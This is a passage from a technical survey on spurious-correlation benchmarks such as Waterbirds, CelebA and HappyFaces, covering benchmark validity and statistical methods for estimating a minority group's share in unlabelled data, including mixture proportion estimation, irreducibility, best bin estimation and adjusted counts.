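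Other complete-correlation sets join two pictures into one. In MNIST–CIFAR, each example combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. The labelled data pair zeros with cars and ones with trucks, and the target data also include zeros with trucks and ones with cars. FashionMNIST–MNIST combines the digits with pictures of clothing, either tops or bottoms. Experimenters can choose any mix rate for these sets, with conflicting groups of equal size.

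The versions made from Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI inherit very uneven conflicting groups. Daniels and colleagues give their shares of the target data at a mix rate of 50%, and keep the proportions fixed when they lower it. The shares at 10% follow by division:

| Dataset | Conflicting groups | Shares at a 50% mix rate | Shares at a 10% mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | Landbirds on water; waterbirds on land | 0.40; 0.10 | 0.08; 0.02 |
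| CelebA-CC | Dark-haired women; blond men | 0.49; 0.01 | 0.098; 0.002 |
| MultiNLI-CC, two classes | Contradictions without negation; other pairs with negation | 0.47; 0.03 | 0.094; 0.006 |

At a mix rate of 10%, one in 500 target images in CelebA-CC shows a blond man. Daniels and colleagues train on batches of 64 target images, so only about one batch in eight contains a blond man. A method that needs examples of both kinds of conflict in each batch will rarely have them, even though the mix rate is the same as in the other two datasets.

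Two other differences in definition can mislead readers comparing papers. For its labelled MNIST–CIFAR data, *Diversify and Disambiguate* reports a "mix ratio" that is 0 under complete correlation and 1 when the labelled data have the same distribution as the uncorrelated target data, so a mix ratio of 1 is a mix rate of 50%. The paper also uses collages of four pictures, each of which predicts the label perfectly in the labelled data. Daniels and colleagues count an example as conflicting if any two concepts disagree. By that definition, a target set in which the four pictures vary independently has a mix rate of 87.5%, since all four agree in only 2 of the 16 combinations.

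### HappyFaces and scoring by mix rate

HappyFaces, an image benchmark from 2022, uses the mix rate in its scoring. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled images include all four combinations. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which combination each unlabelled image shows. Both classifiers are evaluated on a validation set with equal numbers of each combination, and the makers withheld a similar test set.

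One score is the lowest mix rate in the unlabelled data at which both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. The other is the average accuracy over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect method gets 1. A low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer images have an expression that doesn't match the word.

An accuracy of 0.75 on this benchmark is close to chance. Half of the validation images are aligned, and any classifier that has learned the labelled data gets those right. If both classifiers rely only on the word, they give the same answer on each conflicting image, which is right for the word and wrong for the expression. They therefore average 50% on the conflicting images and 75% over the whole set. Two classifiers that guess at random on the conflicting images also average 75% overall.

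The makers' best reported scores at release were 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and 0.903 over the range from 0% to 30%. If the classifiers got all the aligned images right, these scores correspond to 85% and about 81% accuracy on the conflicting images. The range includes a mix rate of zero, where nothing in the unlabelled images separates the two features, so even a very good method would be expected to score lower there. The makers got both scores with their own method, which they had not yet published.

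Daniels and colleagues later scored methods across mix rates in a similar way, but their six datasets do not include HappyFaces, so their scores are not comparable with the 2022 scores.

### Same shares, different difficulty

Datasets with the same mix rate can differ greatly in how badly they mislead a classifier. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) shows this with MRI scans of breast cancer patients, where the task is to tell slices that contain a tumour from slices that do not. They built training and validation sets in which all the tumour slices shared one property of the patient or scanner and all the other slices had a different one, so the mix rate was zero. They tested on 150 randomly chosen patients.

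When the planted correlation was with the strength of the scanner's magnet, an image network scored 99% on validation data and 52% on test data. The network evidently detected a difference between the two kinds of scan that people cannot see. When the correlation was with the patient's ethnicity, the same network, trained on about half as many images, scored 85% on validation data and 72% on test data. A network trained on a small random sample with no planted correlation scored 77% on test data, so the ethnicity correlation did fairly little harm even though it was complete.

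Bell and colleagues built two datasets whose group sizes exactly match those of Waterbirds. Citybirds replaces the land and water backgrounds with urban and rural ones. Animals vs. Plants asks whether a photograph shows an animal or a plant, with the continent where it was taken, Asia or Europe, as the attribute. A linear classifier on pretrained features could identify the continent no better than chance. Under ordinary training, the standard deviation of accuracy across groups was 12.65 points on Waterbirds, 15.57 on Citybirds and 6.47 on Animals vs. Plants. The minority share within each class is 5% in all three datasets, so even a perfect estimate of it would not show that Animals vs. Plants is much less of a problem.

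### Do the benchmarks agree about methods?

Bell and colleagues started from the problem that benchmarks disagree about which methods are best. They correlated the worst-group accuracies that Yang, Zhang and colleagues had published in *Change is Hard* between benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA, and negatively with those on NICO++. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer on group-balanced data, ranked best on Waterbirds and second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores spread about equally on both benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so a ceiling on one of them does not explain the disagreement.

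Three tests have been proposed for whether a benchmark is valid. *ERM failure* requires that ordinary training produce different accuracies in different groups, measured by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. *Discriminative power* requires that methods score differently, measured by the standard deviation of their worst-group accuracies. *Convergent validity* requires that a benchmark's results agree most with those of similar benchmarks.

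The last test needs a measure of resemblance, for which they define a statistic *K*:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{RW}})}{P(Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}\mid X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}},M_{\mathrm{ERM}})}.$$

Here $X^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ and $Y^{\mathrm{WG}}_{\mathrm{test}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst test group, $M_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is a model trained the standard way, and $M_{\mathrm{RW}}$ is the same model trained with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. A high *K* means the reweighted model predicts the worst group's labels much better, so the spurious correlation accounts for much of the difficulty. Convergent validity is the rate at which agreement between benchmarks falls as the difference between their *K* values grows.

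*K* depends on how strongly class and attribute are correlated and how easily the model can learn each. Bell and colleagues tested this on altered versions of Waterbirds. *K* rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. A measure based only on the group counts, such as the mutual information between class and attribute, does not change with either kind of noise.

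Their results are below, from the highest *K* to the lowest. The spreads are in percentage points and the accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark | *K* | Convergent validity | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.34 | 23.61 | 13.90 | DFR | 87.78 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 0.33 | 31.52 | 22.94 | CBLoss | 75.08 |
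| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.41 | 12.65 | 5.31 | LISA | 86.98 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 0.41 | 15.57 | 11.01 | ReWeight | 90.50 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 0.30 | 19.40 | 8.06 | Group DRO | 72.53 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 0.24 | 35.68 | 22.45 | LISA | 71.09 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | −0.01 | 6.47 | 2.96 | Group DRO | 91.75 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.15 | 9.84 | 2.95 | ReSample | 80.00 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 2.16 | CRT | 78.22 |
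| MultiNLI | −0.15 | −0.04 | 10.81 | 10.89 | Group DRO | 75.58 |

ReSample and ReWeight balance the data, CRT retrains the final classifier on balanced data, CBLoss is a loss function for imbalanced classes, and LISA trains on blends of pairs of examples. NICO++ has a *K* of −0.47 and a spread of 11.14 across groups, and the best method on it reached only 37.78%. LISA came first on Waterbirds in these new runs, ahead of DFR, so the ranking of methods varies somewhat even within one benchmark.

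Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of photographs in nine broad categories, fails all three tests, and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail convergent validity. Some of these verdicts are weaker than they look. There is no fixed cut-off, and MetaShift passes on discriminative power with a spread of 2.95 points while ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. ImageNetBG also has no attribute labels, so the methods treated its classes as the groups. Its small spread shows that the classes are about equally hard, but it is little evidence of whether backgrounds mislead the model.

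The verdict on MultiNLI is also doubtful. Its *K* comes from a language model, while the image benchmarks' values come from an image network. Bell and colleagues warn against comparing *K* between the two, but the test of convergent validity compares each benchmark with all the others. The negative *K* is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that reweighting failed on MultiNLI. But group DRO gained 11 points there, so the groups clearly matter, and a low *K* may partly reflect a poor choice of remedy. However, when Bell and colleagues recomputed *K* with group DRO instead of reweighting, the new values had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals across all their datasets.

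They suggest that practitioners compute *K* on their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest value, and use the method that does best on it. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new. The method chosen this way was best, or tied for best, on five. But averaged over all eight, this approach beat group DRO, the best method across all benchmarks, by only about 0.35 points of worst-group accuracy. ReSample, the best method across the valid benchmarks, beat group DRO by about 0.8 points on the same datasets and doesn't require computing *K*. Discarding poor benchmarks seems to have helped more than matching on *K*.

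The recipe also requires group labels. Computing *K* involves using them to weight the training examples and to find the worst test group, and the tests of ERM failure and discriminative power require them too. As Bell and colleagues flipped more of the background labels in Waterbirds, *K* gradually stopped detecting the correlation.

### How much room is left?

*SAGE*, from 2026, still evaluates its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift. On the first two, worst-group accuracy with group labels has barely improved since 2019, when Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. The best figures that *SAGE* lists are 92.9% and 88.9%. Progress has come mostly in methods that use no group labels. *SAGE* reaches 89.5% and 85.7% without them, 3.4 and 3.2 points below the best figures. On MetaShift, its 79.1% is the highest score in the comparison, slightly above the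 78.3% of the best method that uses group labels for validation.

Differences of this size are hard to measure on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 2.3 points for their 88.9%, based on the number of test images, which implies that the worst group has about 190 images. A gap of 3.2 points is then about six images. The ranges of a few tenths of a point that *SAGE* reports for its own method on Waterbirds and CelebA show the variation between three training runs and do not include the uncertainty from the limited number of test images.

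Bell and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its binary gender labels, assigned by annotators, reinforce views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. Dropping CelebA would remove the standard example of imbalance in a single class. NICO++ leaves far more room for improvement, but its negative *K* suggests that something other than spurious correlation makes it hard.

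## Can the share be recovered from unlabelled data at all?

Recovering the minority's share from unlabelled data requires an assumption about what conflicting examples look like. Without one, the data give at best a lower limit on the share, however many images there are.

Statisticians call the problem *mixture proportion estimation*. Under complete correlation, the labelled data are a sample of aligned images, and the target data contain both kinds. If $P$ is the distribution of aligned images, $N$ that of conflicting images and $U$ that of the target data, then

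$$U = (1-\pi)P + \pi N,$$

where π, without a subscript, is the mix rate of the target data. Samples from $P$ and $U$ are available, but none from $N$. Most papers on the subject estimate the share of the component they can sample, which is 1 − π here. An estimate that is too high in those papers therefore corresponds to a minority share that is too low.

### Many shares fit the same data

Suppose a detector classifies each image as "match" or "mismatch" by whether the bird and the background seem to belong together, and is right 80% of the time. Its outputs are distributed as $P$ = (0.8, 0.2) for aligned images and $N$ = (0.2, 0.8) for conflicting ones. If 10% of the target images are conflicting, $U$ = (0.74, 0.26).

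Someone who knows $P$ and $U$ exactly, but not $N$, can assume any share π′ and work out what the conflicting images would have to look like, which is $(U-(1-\pi')P)/\pi'$:

| Assumed share | "Match" among conflicting images | "Mismatch" among conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −40% | 140% |
| 7.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% (true) | 20% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% |
| 100% | 74% | 26% |

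The first row is impossible, but all the others fit $U$ perfectly. More data would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of both distributions. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general method for constructing such alternatives, which is to move some of $P$ from the aligned part into the unseen component. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that even π = 1, where there are no aligned images, cannot be excluded from the data.

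The data rule out shares below 7.5%. "Match" makes up 80% of the readings in $P$ but only 74% in $U$, so $P$ can account for at most 0.74/0.8, or 92.5%, of the target data.

### The largest removable proportion

The 92.5% is an instance of a quantity usually written κ, the largest proportion of one distribution that fits inside another:

$$\kappa(U|P) = \max\{\alpha \in [0,1] : U = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)G \text{ for some distribution } G\}.$$

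Let $u$, $p$ and $n$ be the densities of $U$, $P$ and $N$. After removing a proportion α of $P$, the remainder $u(x)-\alpha p(x)$ must not be negative for any image $x$, so α can be no larger than the smallest ratio of $u$ to $p$. Substituting the mixture for $u$ gives

$$\kappa(U|P) = \inf_{x:\,p(x)>0}\frac{u(x)}{p(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\inf_{x:\,p(x)>0}\frac{n(x)}{p(x)} = 1-\pi+\pi\,\kappa(N|P),$$

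and therefore

$$1-\kappa(U|P) = \pi\,(1-\kappa(N|P)) \le \pi.$$

The left side depends only on $P$ and $U$, so we can estimate it accurately with enough data. The right side is the true share multiplied by 1 − κ(N|P), where κ(N|P) is the largest fraction of $N$ that $P$ could account for. In the example, κ(N|P) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the right side is 10% × 0.75, which gives the 7.5%.

Scott (2019), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation*, interprets κ(U|P) as the slope of a curve at its right-hand end. The curve plots the true positive rate of the best possible classifier for telling $U$ from $P$ against its false positive rate. In the example, the last stretch of the curve runs from (0.2, 0.26) to (1, 1), a slope of 0.925.

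The value of κ(N|P) depends on the features as well as the images. With two such detectors that err independently, the smallest ratio is 0.04/0.64, and the lower limit rises from 7.5% to 9.4%. With three, the limit is 9.8%. Extra features can only bring the limit closer to the true share, as long as the distributions are known exactly.

### Irreducibility

The limit equals the true share when κ(N|P) is zero, meaning that $N$ is not itself a mixture containing some of $P$. Blanchard and colleagues call such an $N$ a "proper novelty distribution", and later papers call it *irreducible* with respect to $P$.

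For birds, it is enough for one kind of aligned image to be absent, or almost absent, from the conflicting images. An image of an albatross over open ocean would qualify if the features clearly identify both the albatross and the ocean. All the other images can be ambiguous.

Irreducibility fails when every kind of aligned image has lookalikes among the conflicting ones. Errors in the class labels could cause this. For example, an image of a gull over the sea mislabelled as a landbird counts as conflicting but looks just like an aligned image. If such errors affect aligned images at random and account for a tenth of the conflicting images, then κ(N|P) is at least 0.1, and a true share of 5% appears as 4.5% or less.

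The share can still be recovered when the two distributions overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions, which overlap everywhere. Irreducibility holds if their means differ and the one available for sampling has at least as large a standard deviation as the other, because the ratio $n/p$ then falls to zero in at least one tail. It fails if the conflicting examples have the larger standard deviation. With aligned scores of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and conflicting scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 2, κ(N|P) is about 0.42, so a true share of 10% would be estimated as 5.8%.

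Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, describe practical cases where irreducibility fails. In radiation detection, for example, the energies of gamma rays from a caesium source can all lie within the range of the background radiation. They tested four existing estimators on ten set-ups in which irreducibility did not hold. Of the 40 average estimates, 37 were too high, and the mean absolute errors ranged from 0.034 to 0.240. The equivalent error for a minority share is an estimate that is too low.

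They also prove that a weaker condition is enough. It requires knowing, for some kind of example, the highest probability that such an example comes from the sampled component. In the two-value example, 0.72/0.74, or 97.3%, of the "match" images in the target data are aligned. Multiplying this by 0.925 gives 0.9, the true aligned share. A correction based on this condition reduced the error in 38 of the 40 cases. For birds, finding the 97.3% would require group labels on some target images.

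Even irreducibility does not guarantee a good estimate from a finite sample. Blanchard and colleagues construct a lower confidence limit for π that holds for any distributions, and prove that no useful upper limit of this kind exists for continuous features. Conflicting images can always be too similar to aligned ones for the sample to reveal the difference. Data can therefore show that a target set contains conflicting images, but cannot rule them out.

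They also prove that no estimator has a guaranteed rate of convergence under irreducibility alone. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a guaranteed rate under a stronger condition, of the kind later papers call an anchor set. It requires a region where aligned images occur and conflicting images never do.

### Best bin estimation, step by step

For any set of images $A$ that occurs in $P$, the mixture formula implies that π is at least $1-U(A)/P(A)$, where $U(A)$ and $P(A)$ are the fractions of target and aligned images that fall in $A$. *Best bin estimation*, a method that Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, uses a classifier to find a good set. Applied to birds, it works as follows:

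1. Split the aligned sample and the target sample into a training part and a held-out part each.
2. Train a classifier to tell aligned images from target images. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for images more typical of the aligned sample.
3. Score the held-out images. For each threshold $c$, compute $q_P(c)$ and $q_U(c)$, the fractions of aligned and target images that score at least $c$.
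4. Choose the threshold that minimises
$$\frac{q_U(c) + (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon}{q_P(c)}, \qquad \varepsilon = \left(n_U^{-1/2} + n_P^{-1/2}\right)\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}.$$
Here ε is a margin for sampling error, $n_U$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of held-out images, δ is the permitted probability of error and γ is a small constant.
5. Take $q_U/q_P$ at that threshold as the estimate of 1 − π.

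The margin in step 4 penalises thresholds that few aligned images reach, because the ratio there is mostly noise. If no conflicting image scores above the chosen threshold, the estimate converges to the true share, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample size. Otherwise the estimated minority share is too low by $\pi q_N/q_P$, where $q_N$ is the fraction of conflicting images above the threshold.

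Suppose that 10% of the target images are conflicting, and that 40% of aligned images and 4% of conflicting ones score above the threshold. Then 36.4% of target images score above it, which is 0.91 times the rate for aligned images, so the estimated share is 9%. The bias is only one point, but the standard error is about 5 points with 1,000 held-out images of each kind, and still 1.6 points with 10,000. Measuring a small minority share takes a lot of data because the estimate is 1 minus a ratio close to 1.

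Garg and colleagues report estimation errors for unlabelled data in which the true share was 50%. The error was 0.176 for an image network telling cats from dogs, and 0.023 for a simpler network telling handwritten 1s from 7s. These figures are for classifiers whose training stopped at the best point, as judged with fully labelled data. Without early stopping, the network memorises which images came from the unlabelled sample, and the estimates get worse. A refined version of the method repeatedly estimates the share, discards the unlabelled images that look most like $P$, and trains again. This version doesn't need early stopping, and it reduced the two errors to 0.078 and 0.003. An error of 0.078 may be acceptable when the true share is 50%, but it is larger than the minority's entire share of the Waterbirds training data.

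Step 2 may also be harder for birds and backgrounds than for cats and dogs. If the two bird types are equally common and have the same conflicting share, waterbirds and water backgrounds each make up half of both $P$ and $U$. Only the combination of bird and background distinguishes the two samples. A logistic regression that adds up separate evidence from bird type and background could not tell the samples apart, and best bin estimation would return a share near zero.

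### Independence in place of irreducibility

Two papers from 2026 show that the share can be identifiable even when irreducibility fails, if certain features are independent within a component. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) starts from two datasets that contain the same two components in different proportions. A pure sample of $P$ alongside $U$ is a special case. For each candidate share, the method subtracts one dataset from the other, as in the two-value example, to get the implied distribution of the unseen component. If two features are independent in the true $N$, they are also independent in the distribution implied by the true share, but generally not in those implied by other shares.

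The two independent detectors from above show how this works:

| Readings | $P$ | $N$ | $U$ at π = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, match | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Match, mismatch | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mismatch, match | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mismatch, mismatch | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |

Irreducibility fails here, and the ratios show only that the share is at least 9.4%. But the covariance between the two readings among the implied conflicting images changes with the assumed share. It is −0.026 at 9.4% and +0.09 at 20%, and it is zero only at 10%, the true share.

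The estimate is reliable only if the independence assumption holds. Suppose that each detector is still right 80% of the time, but that both say "match" on 10% of conflicting images instead of 4%. The covariance is then zero at a share of 8.6%, and the mistake can't be detected from the data. Two yes/no readings give one equation for one unknown, so a solution usually exists whether or not the assumption is true. Features with more values allow the assumption to be checked. If one feature has $a$ values and the other $b$, independence imposes $(a-1)(b-1)$ equations, and if the assumption is false, usually no share satisfies them all.

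Hirose and colleagues turn this check into a statistical test that needs no group labels or known shares. In simulations at the 5% significance level, the test wrongly rejected independence in about 4% of trials. When the two features had a correlation of 0.2, it detected the dependence in 57% of trials with 500 examples per dataset and 99% with 2,000. The first component made up 80% of one dataset and 20% of the other, a much larger difference than that between a pure sample and one with a 5% minority.

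On four datasets altered to violate irreducibility and satisfy independence, Hirose and colleagues' estimator had lower errors than three methods that rely on irreducibility or a variant of it. Its mean errors were between 0.013 and 0.053. The unsampled component made up at least 30% of the unlabelled data in these tests, so they provide little evidence about small minorities. On unaltered medical and agricultural data, the estimator's errors were between 0.018 and 0.050 when the true share was 50%, but Hirose and colleagues used labelled data to find the independent pairs of features.

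Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, extend the approach to mixtures of more than two components, without pure samples. They require at least as many datasets as components, and the datasets must contain the components in sufficiently different proportions. Each component must also have some pair of independent features. Further conditions rule out cases where a combination of several components happens to look independent too.

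They also explain which assumptions data can test. $P$ and $U$ determine κ(U|P) but not whether κ(N|P) is zero, because nobody observes $N$ or the true share, so irreducibility is not testable in general from such data. Independence is partly testable, because one can construct the implied component and check it on held-out images. The assumption is wrong if the check fails at every possible share, but even if it succeeds at some share, the real conflicting images may still lack the property, as the 8.6% example shows.

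The obvious pair of features for Waterbirds, the bird and the background, does not work because each determines the other among conflicting images, where waterbirds are always on land and landbirds always on water. Treating each class separately removes this dependence, but the share still cannot be recovered from these two features. Landbirds on land and landbirds on water show the same kinds of bird, so if species does not affect the choice of background, the two features are independent in every mixture of these groups, and every candidate share passes the independence test. Hirose and colleagues' method needs two features that both differ between the components. Within one class, these would have to be two background features that are independent among water scenes. Such a pair may be hard to find, because whether the water is a lake or an ocean probably affects most features of the scene.

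### Four groups under complete correlation

With two classes and two backgrounds, the target data are a mixture of four groups:

$$U = w_{LL}P_{LL} + w_{WW}P_{WW} + w_{LW}N_{LW} + w_{WL}N_{WL}.$$

The first subscript gives the bird type and the second the background (L for land, W for water). The mix rate is $w_{LW}+w_{WL}$. Under complete correlation, each class in the labelled data contains only one aligned group, so splitting the data by class label gives a separate sample of each.

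Scott describes a solution for a similar problem, in which test data contain two known classes and an unknown remainder. Here, that method would estimate $w_{LL}$ by κ(U|P_LL) and $w_{WW}$ by κ(U|P_WW), then subtract both from 1 to estimate the mix rate. Each estimate relies on its own irreducibility condition. For landbirds on land, some images must have practically no counterpart in any of the other three groups. If a condition fails, the estimate of that aligned share is too high, and the remainder is again only a lower bound on the mix rate.

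Even a perfect estimate of the remainder does not show how it divides between landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. There is no separate sample of either group, so without a further assumption any division is consistent with the data. The marginal independence results do not directly solve this problem, since they need at least four datasets for four components and complete correlation leaves only three (the two aligned groups and the target data). Class labels on the target data would solve it, because the landbirds and waterbirds could then be treated as two separate two-component problems, each giving the share of conflicting examples within its class.

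### How other shifts get counted as minority

Keeping the aligned groups separate also avoids a serious error. Suppose the labelled data are 80% landbirds on land and 20% waterbirds on water, and the target data contain the same two groups in equal numbers, with no conflicting images. Pooling the labelled data into a single $P$ gives κ(U|P) = 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which wrongly implies that 37.5% of the target images are conflicting.

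The mixture formula assumes that aligned images have the same distribution in the labelled and the target data. Let $Q$ be their distribution in the target data. If no conflicting image resembles an aligned one, the estimate becomes

$$1-\kappa(U|P) = \pi + (1-\pi)(1-\kappa(Q|P)).$$

The second term is a false minority. If the true mix rate is 5%, and 5% of the aligned target images show birds in snow, which the labelled data lack, the estimate is 9.75%. Kinds of image that are missing from the target data cause even larger errors. If the labelled data include albatrosses and the target data have none, the smallest ratio of $u$ to $p$ is zero and the estimate is 100%. Best bin estimation is less extreme on small samples because it penalises small bins, but this helps less as the data grow. Under such shifts, the supposed lower limit can lie far above the true share.

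The same problem arises in novelty detection. *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift* (2024) shows that a change in the proportions of known categories breaks the common assumption that every non-novel example is equally likely to appear in the labelled data, whatever its features. *Subject Information Extraction for Novelty Detection with Domain Shifts* (2025) describes a test in which the digit 0 is normal, the other digits are novel, and the zeros in the test data have a green background absent from training. Standard methods often mistake normal examples on new backgrounds for novel ones.

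Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, study how to detect a new class when the known classes also change. They prove that conditions sufficient for detection when only the class proportions change are not enough under more general shifts. For any algorithm, there are cases where it does no better than chance, even though they meet one such condition and some classifier could solve them perfectly.

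They also give two assumptions that are enough to recover the mix rate with unlimited data. For birds, these would be that conflicting images never look like aligned ones, and that every kind of aligned image in the target data also occurs in the labelled data, in any proportion. The mix rate is then the fraction of target images whose kind doesn't occur in the labelled data. A change in class balance or a shortage of albatrosses no longer affects the estimate, but birds in snow still count as conflicting if the labelled data contain none.

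## How is the share estimated when some examples have group labels?

The simplest way to estimate a minority group's share is to label a random sample and count the group's members. Group labels also make the irreducibility assumption unnecessary, because labelled conflicting images are examples of the component that would otherwise be unseen.

### Counting a random sample

Suppose someone labels the backgrounds of *n* randomly chosen images from one class and finds *k* conflicting ones. The estimated share is *k*/*n*. If the true within-class share is *s*, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, and the chance of finding no conflicting image at all is $(1-s)^n$.

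| True share | Labels | Expected conflicting images | Standard error | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 2.2 points | 0.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 1.0 point | 37% |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 1.0 point | below 0.1% |
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 0.4 points | 0.7% |

For a small share, the relative error is about one over the square root of the number of conflicting images found, so it is roughly 45% with five such images and 20% with 25. If the true share were 3%, a sample of 100 images would contain no conflicting images about 5% of the time, so finding none doesn't mean the share is zero.

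Class labels make counting more efficient, because they allow sampling from one class at a time. A random sample of 100 images from the whole Waterbirds training set contains 1.2 waterbirds on land on average, and has a 31% chance of containing none. A random sample of 100 images from the waterbird class contains about five waterbirds on land on average.

The count is valid only for the dataset that the sample came from, so counting groups in the evenly split Waterbirds validation set does not measure their share in the training set. Estimating the training set's share from those labels requires a classifier.

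### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier trained on the labelled images can flag the unlabelled images that it takes to be conflicting. The fraction it flags is usually a poor estimate of the share. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the fraction of conflicting images that the classifier flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, the fraction of aligned images that it flags. The flagged fraction *q* is then

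$$q = s\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-s)\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

If 5% of the images belong to the minority group, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% flags 4% + 9.5% = 13.5% of all images. Most of the flags are false alarms, because aligned images are much more common. For this classifier, false alarms and misses cancel only when the true share is one third. Counting flags overestimates smaller shares and underestimates larger ones.

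Solving the equation for *s* gives the *adjusted count*:

$$\hat{s} = \frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

In the example, this is (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%. The two rates have to come from labelled images that the classifier didn't train on, since a network can fit its training images perfectly.

The estimate is very sensitive to the FPR. If the true FPR is 10%, assuming 8% gives an estimate of 7.6%, and assuming 12% gives 2.2%. Errors in the TPR matter much less. Assuming a TPR of 70% gives 5.8%, and assuming 90% gives 4.4%. Fortunately, the FPR is measured on aligned images, which are easy to find.

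Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, derive the estimator's error. When unlabelled images are plentiful, and $n_0$ aligned and $n_1$ conflicting images have labels, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{(1-s)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}+\frac{s^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1}\right].$$

For the classifier above, with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting labelled images, the adjusted count has a standard error of 4.4 points. If those 100 images are a random sample, counting the conflicting ones directly gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the classifier makes the estimate worse here. With a TPR of 80%, the adjusted count would do better only if the FPR were about 2% or lower. The adjusted count is therefore mainly useful when the labels come from a different dataset or the labelled images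 are not a random sample.

Vaz and colleagues also prove that no method's mean squared error can shrink faster than one over the number of labelled examples, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

Any numerical score can replace the flag. The estimate is the mean score of the unlabelled images minus that of the aligned ones, divided by the mean score of the conflicting images minus that of the aligned ones. Vaz and colleagues call this the *ratio estimator* and compared versions of it on five datasets, including spam emails and breast cancer records, with 150 labelled examples of each kind and true shares from 10% to 50%. It generally did better than uncorrected counting, except near 50%, where the labelled and unlabelled data had the same proportions. Scores that estimated a probability did better than yes/no flags in nearly every test. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true share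 at least 95% of the time in all settings but one, where they did so 94% of the time.

If a few labels from the target data are also available, one can average the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated mean squared error. When the two are about equally accurate, this cuts the error by roughly 30%. When one is much more accurate, the average is about as good as the better one alone.

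### Several groups, and expectation-maximisation

The adjusted count extends to any number of groups. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that the classifier assigns an image from group *j* to group *i*, $q_i$ the fraction of unlabelled images that it assigns to group *i*, and $w_j$ the unknown share of group *j*. Then

$$q_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\,w_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The matrix *C* is the classifier's confusion matrix, and solving these equations gives the shares. Black box shift estimation (BBSE), which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018, solves an equivalent system for the ratio of each group's unlabelled share to its labelled share. If the classifier can hardly distinguish two groups, their columns in *C* are nearly the same, and small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the shares. The solution can even contain negative shares. Vaz and colleagues replace such a solution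 with the nearest valid set of shares, which reduced the error in their simulations, especially for small samples.

*Expectation-maximisation* (EM), which Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker applied to this problem in 2002, uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. Suppose that the labelled data have a conflicting share of $s_0$, and that a classifier trained on them gives image $x_i$ a probability $p_i$ of being conflicting. Starting from a guess $s^{(0)}$, each round has two steps:

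$$p_i^{(t)} = \frac{\dfrac{s^{(t)}}{s_0}\,p_i}{\dfrac{s^{(t)}}{s_0}\,p_i+\dfrac{1-s^{(t)}}{1-s_0}\,(1-p_i)}, \qquad s^{(t+1)} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^{(t)}.$$

The first step corrects each probability for the current estimate of the share. The second step averages the corrected probabilities over the *m* unlabelled images to get a new estimate.

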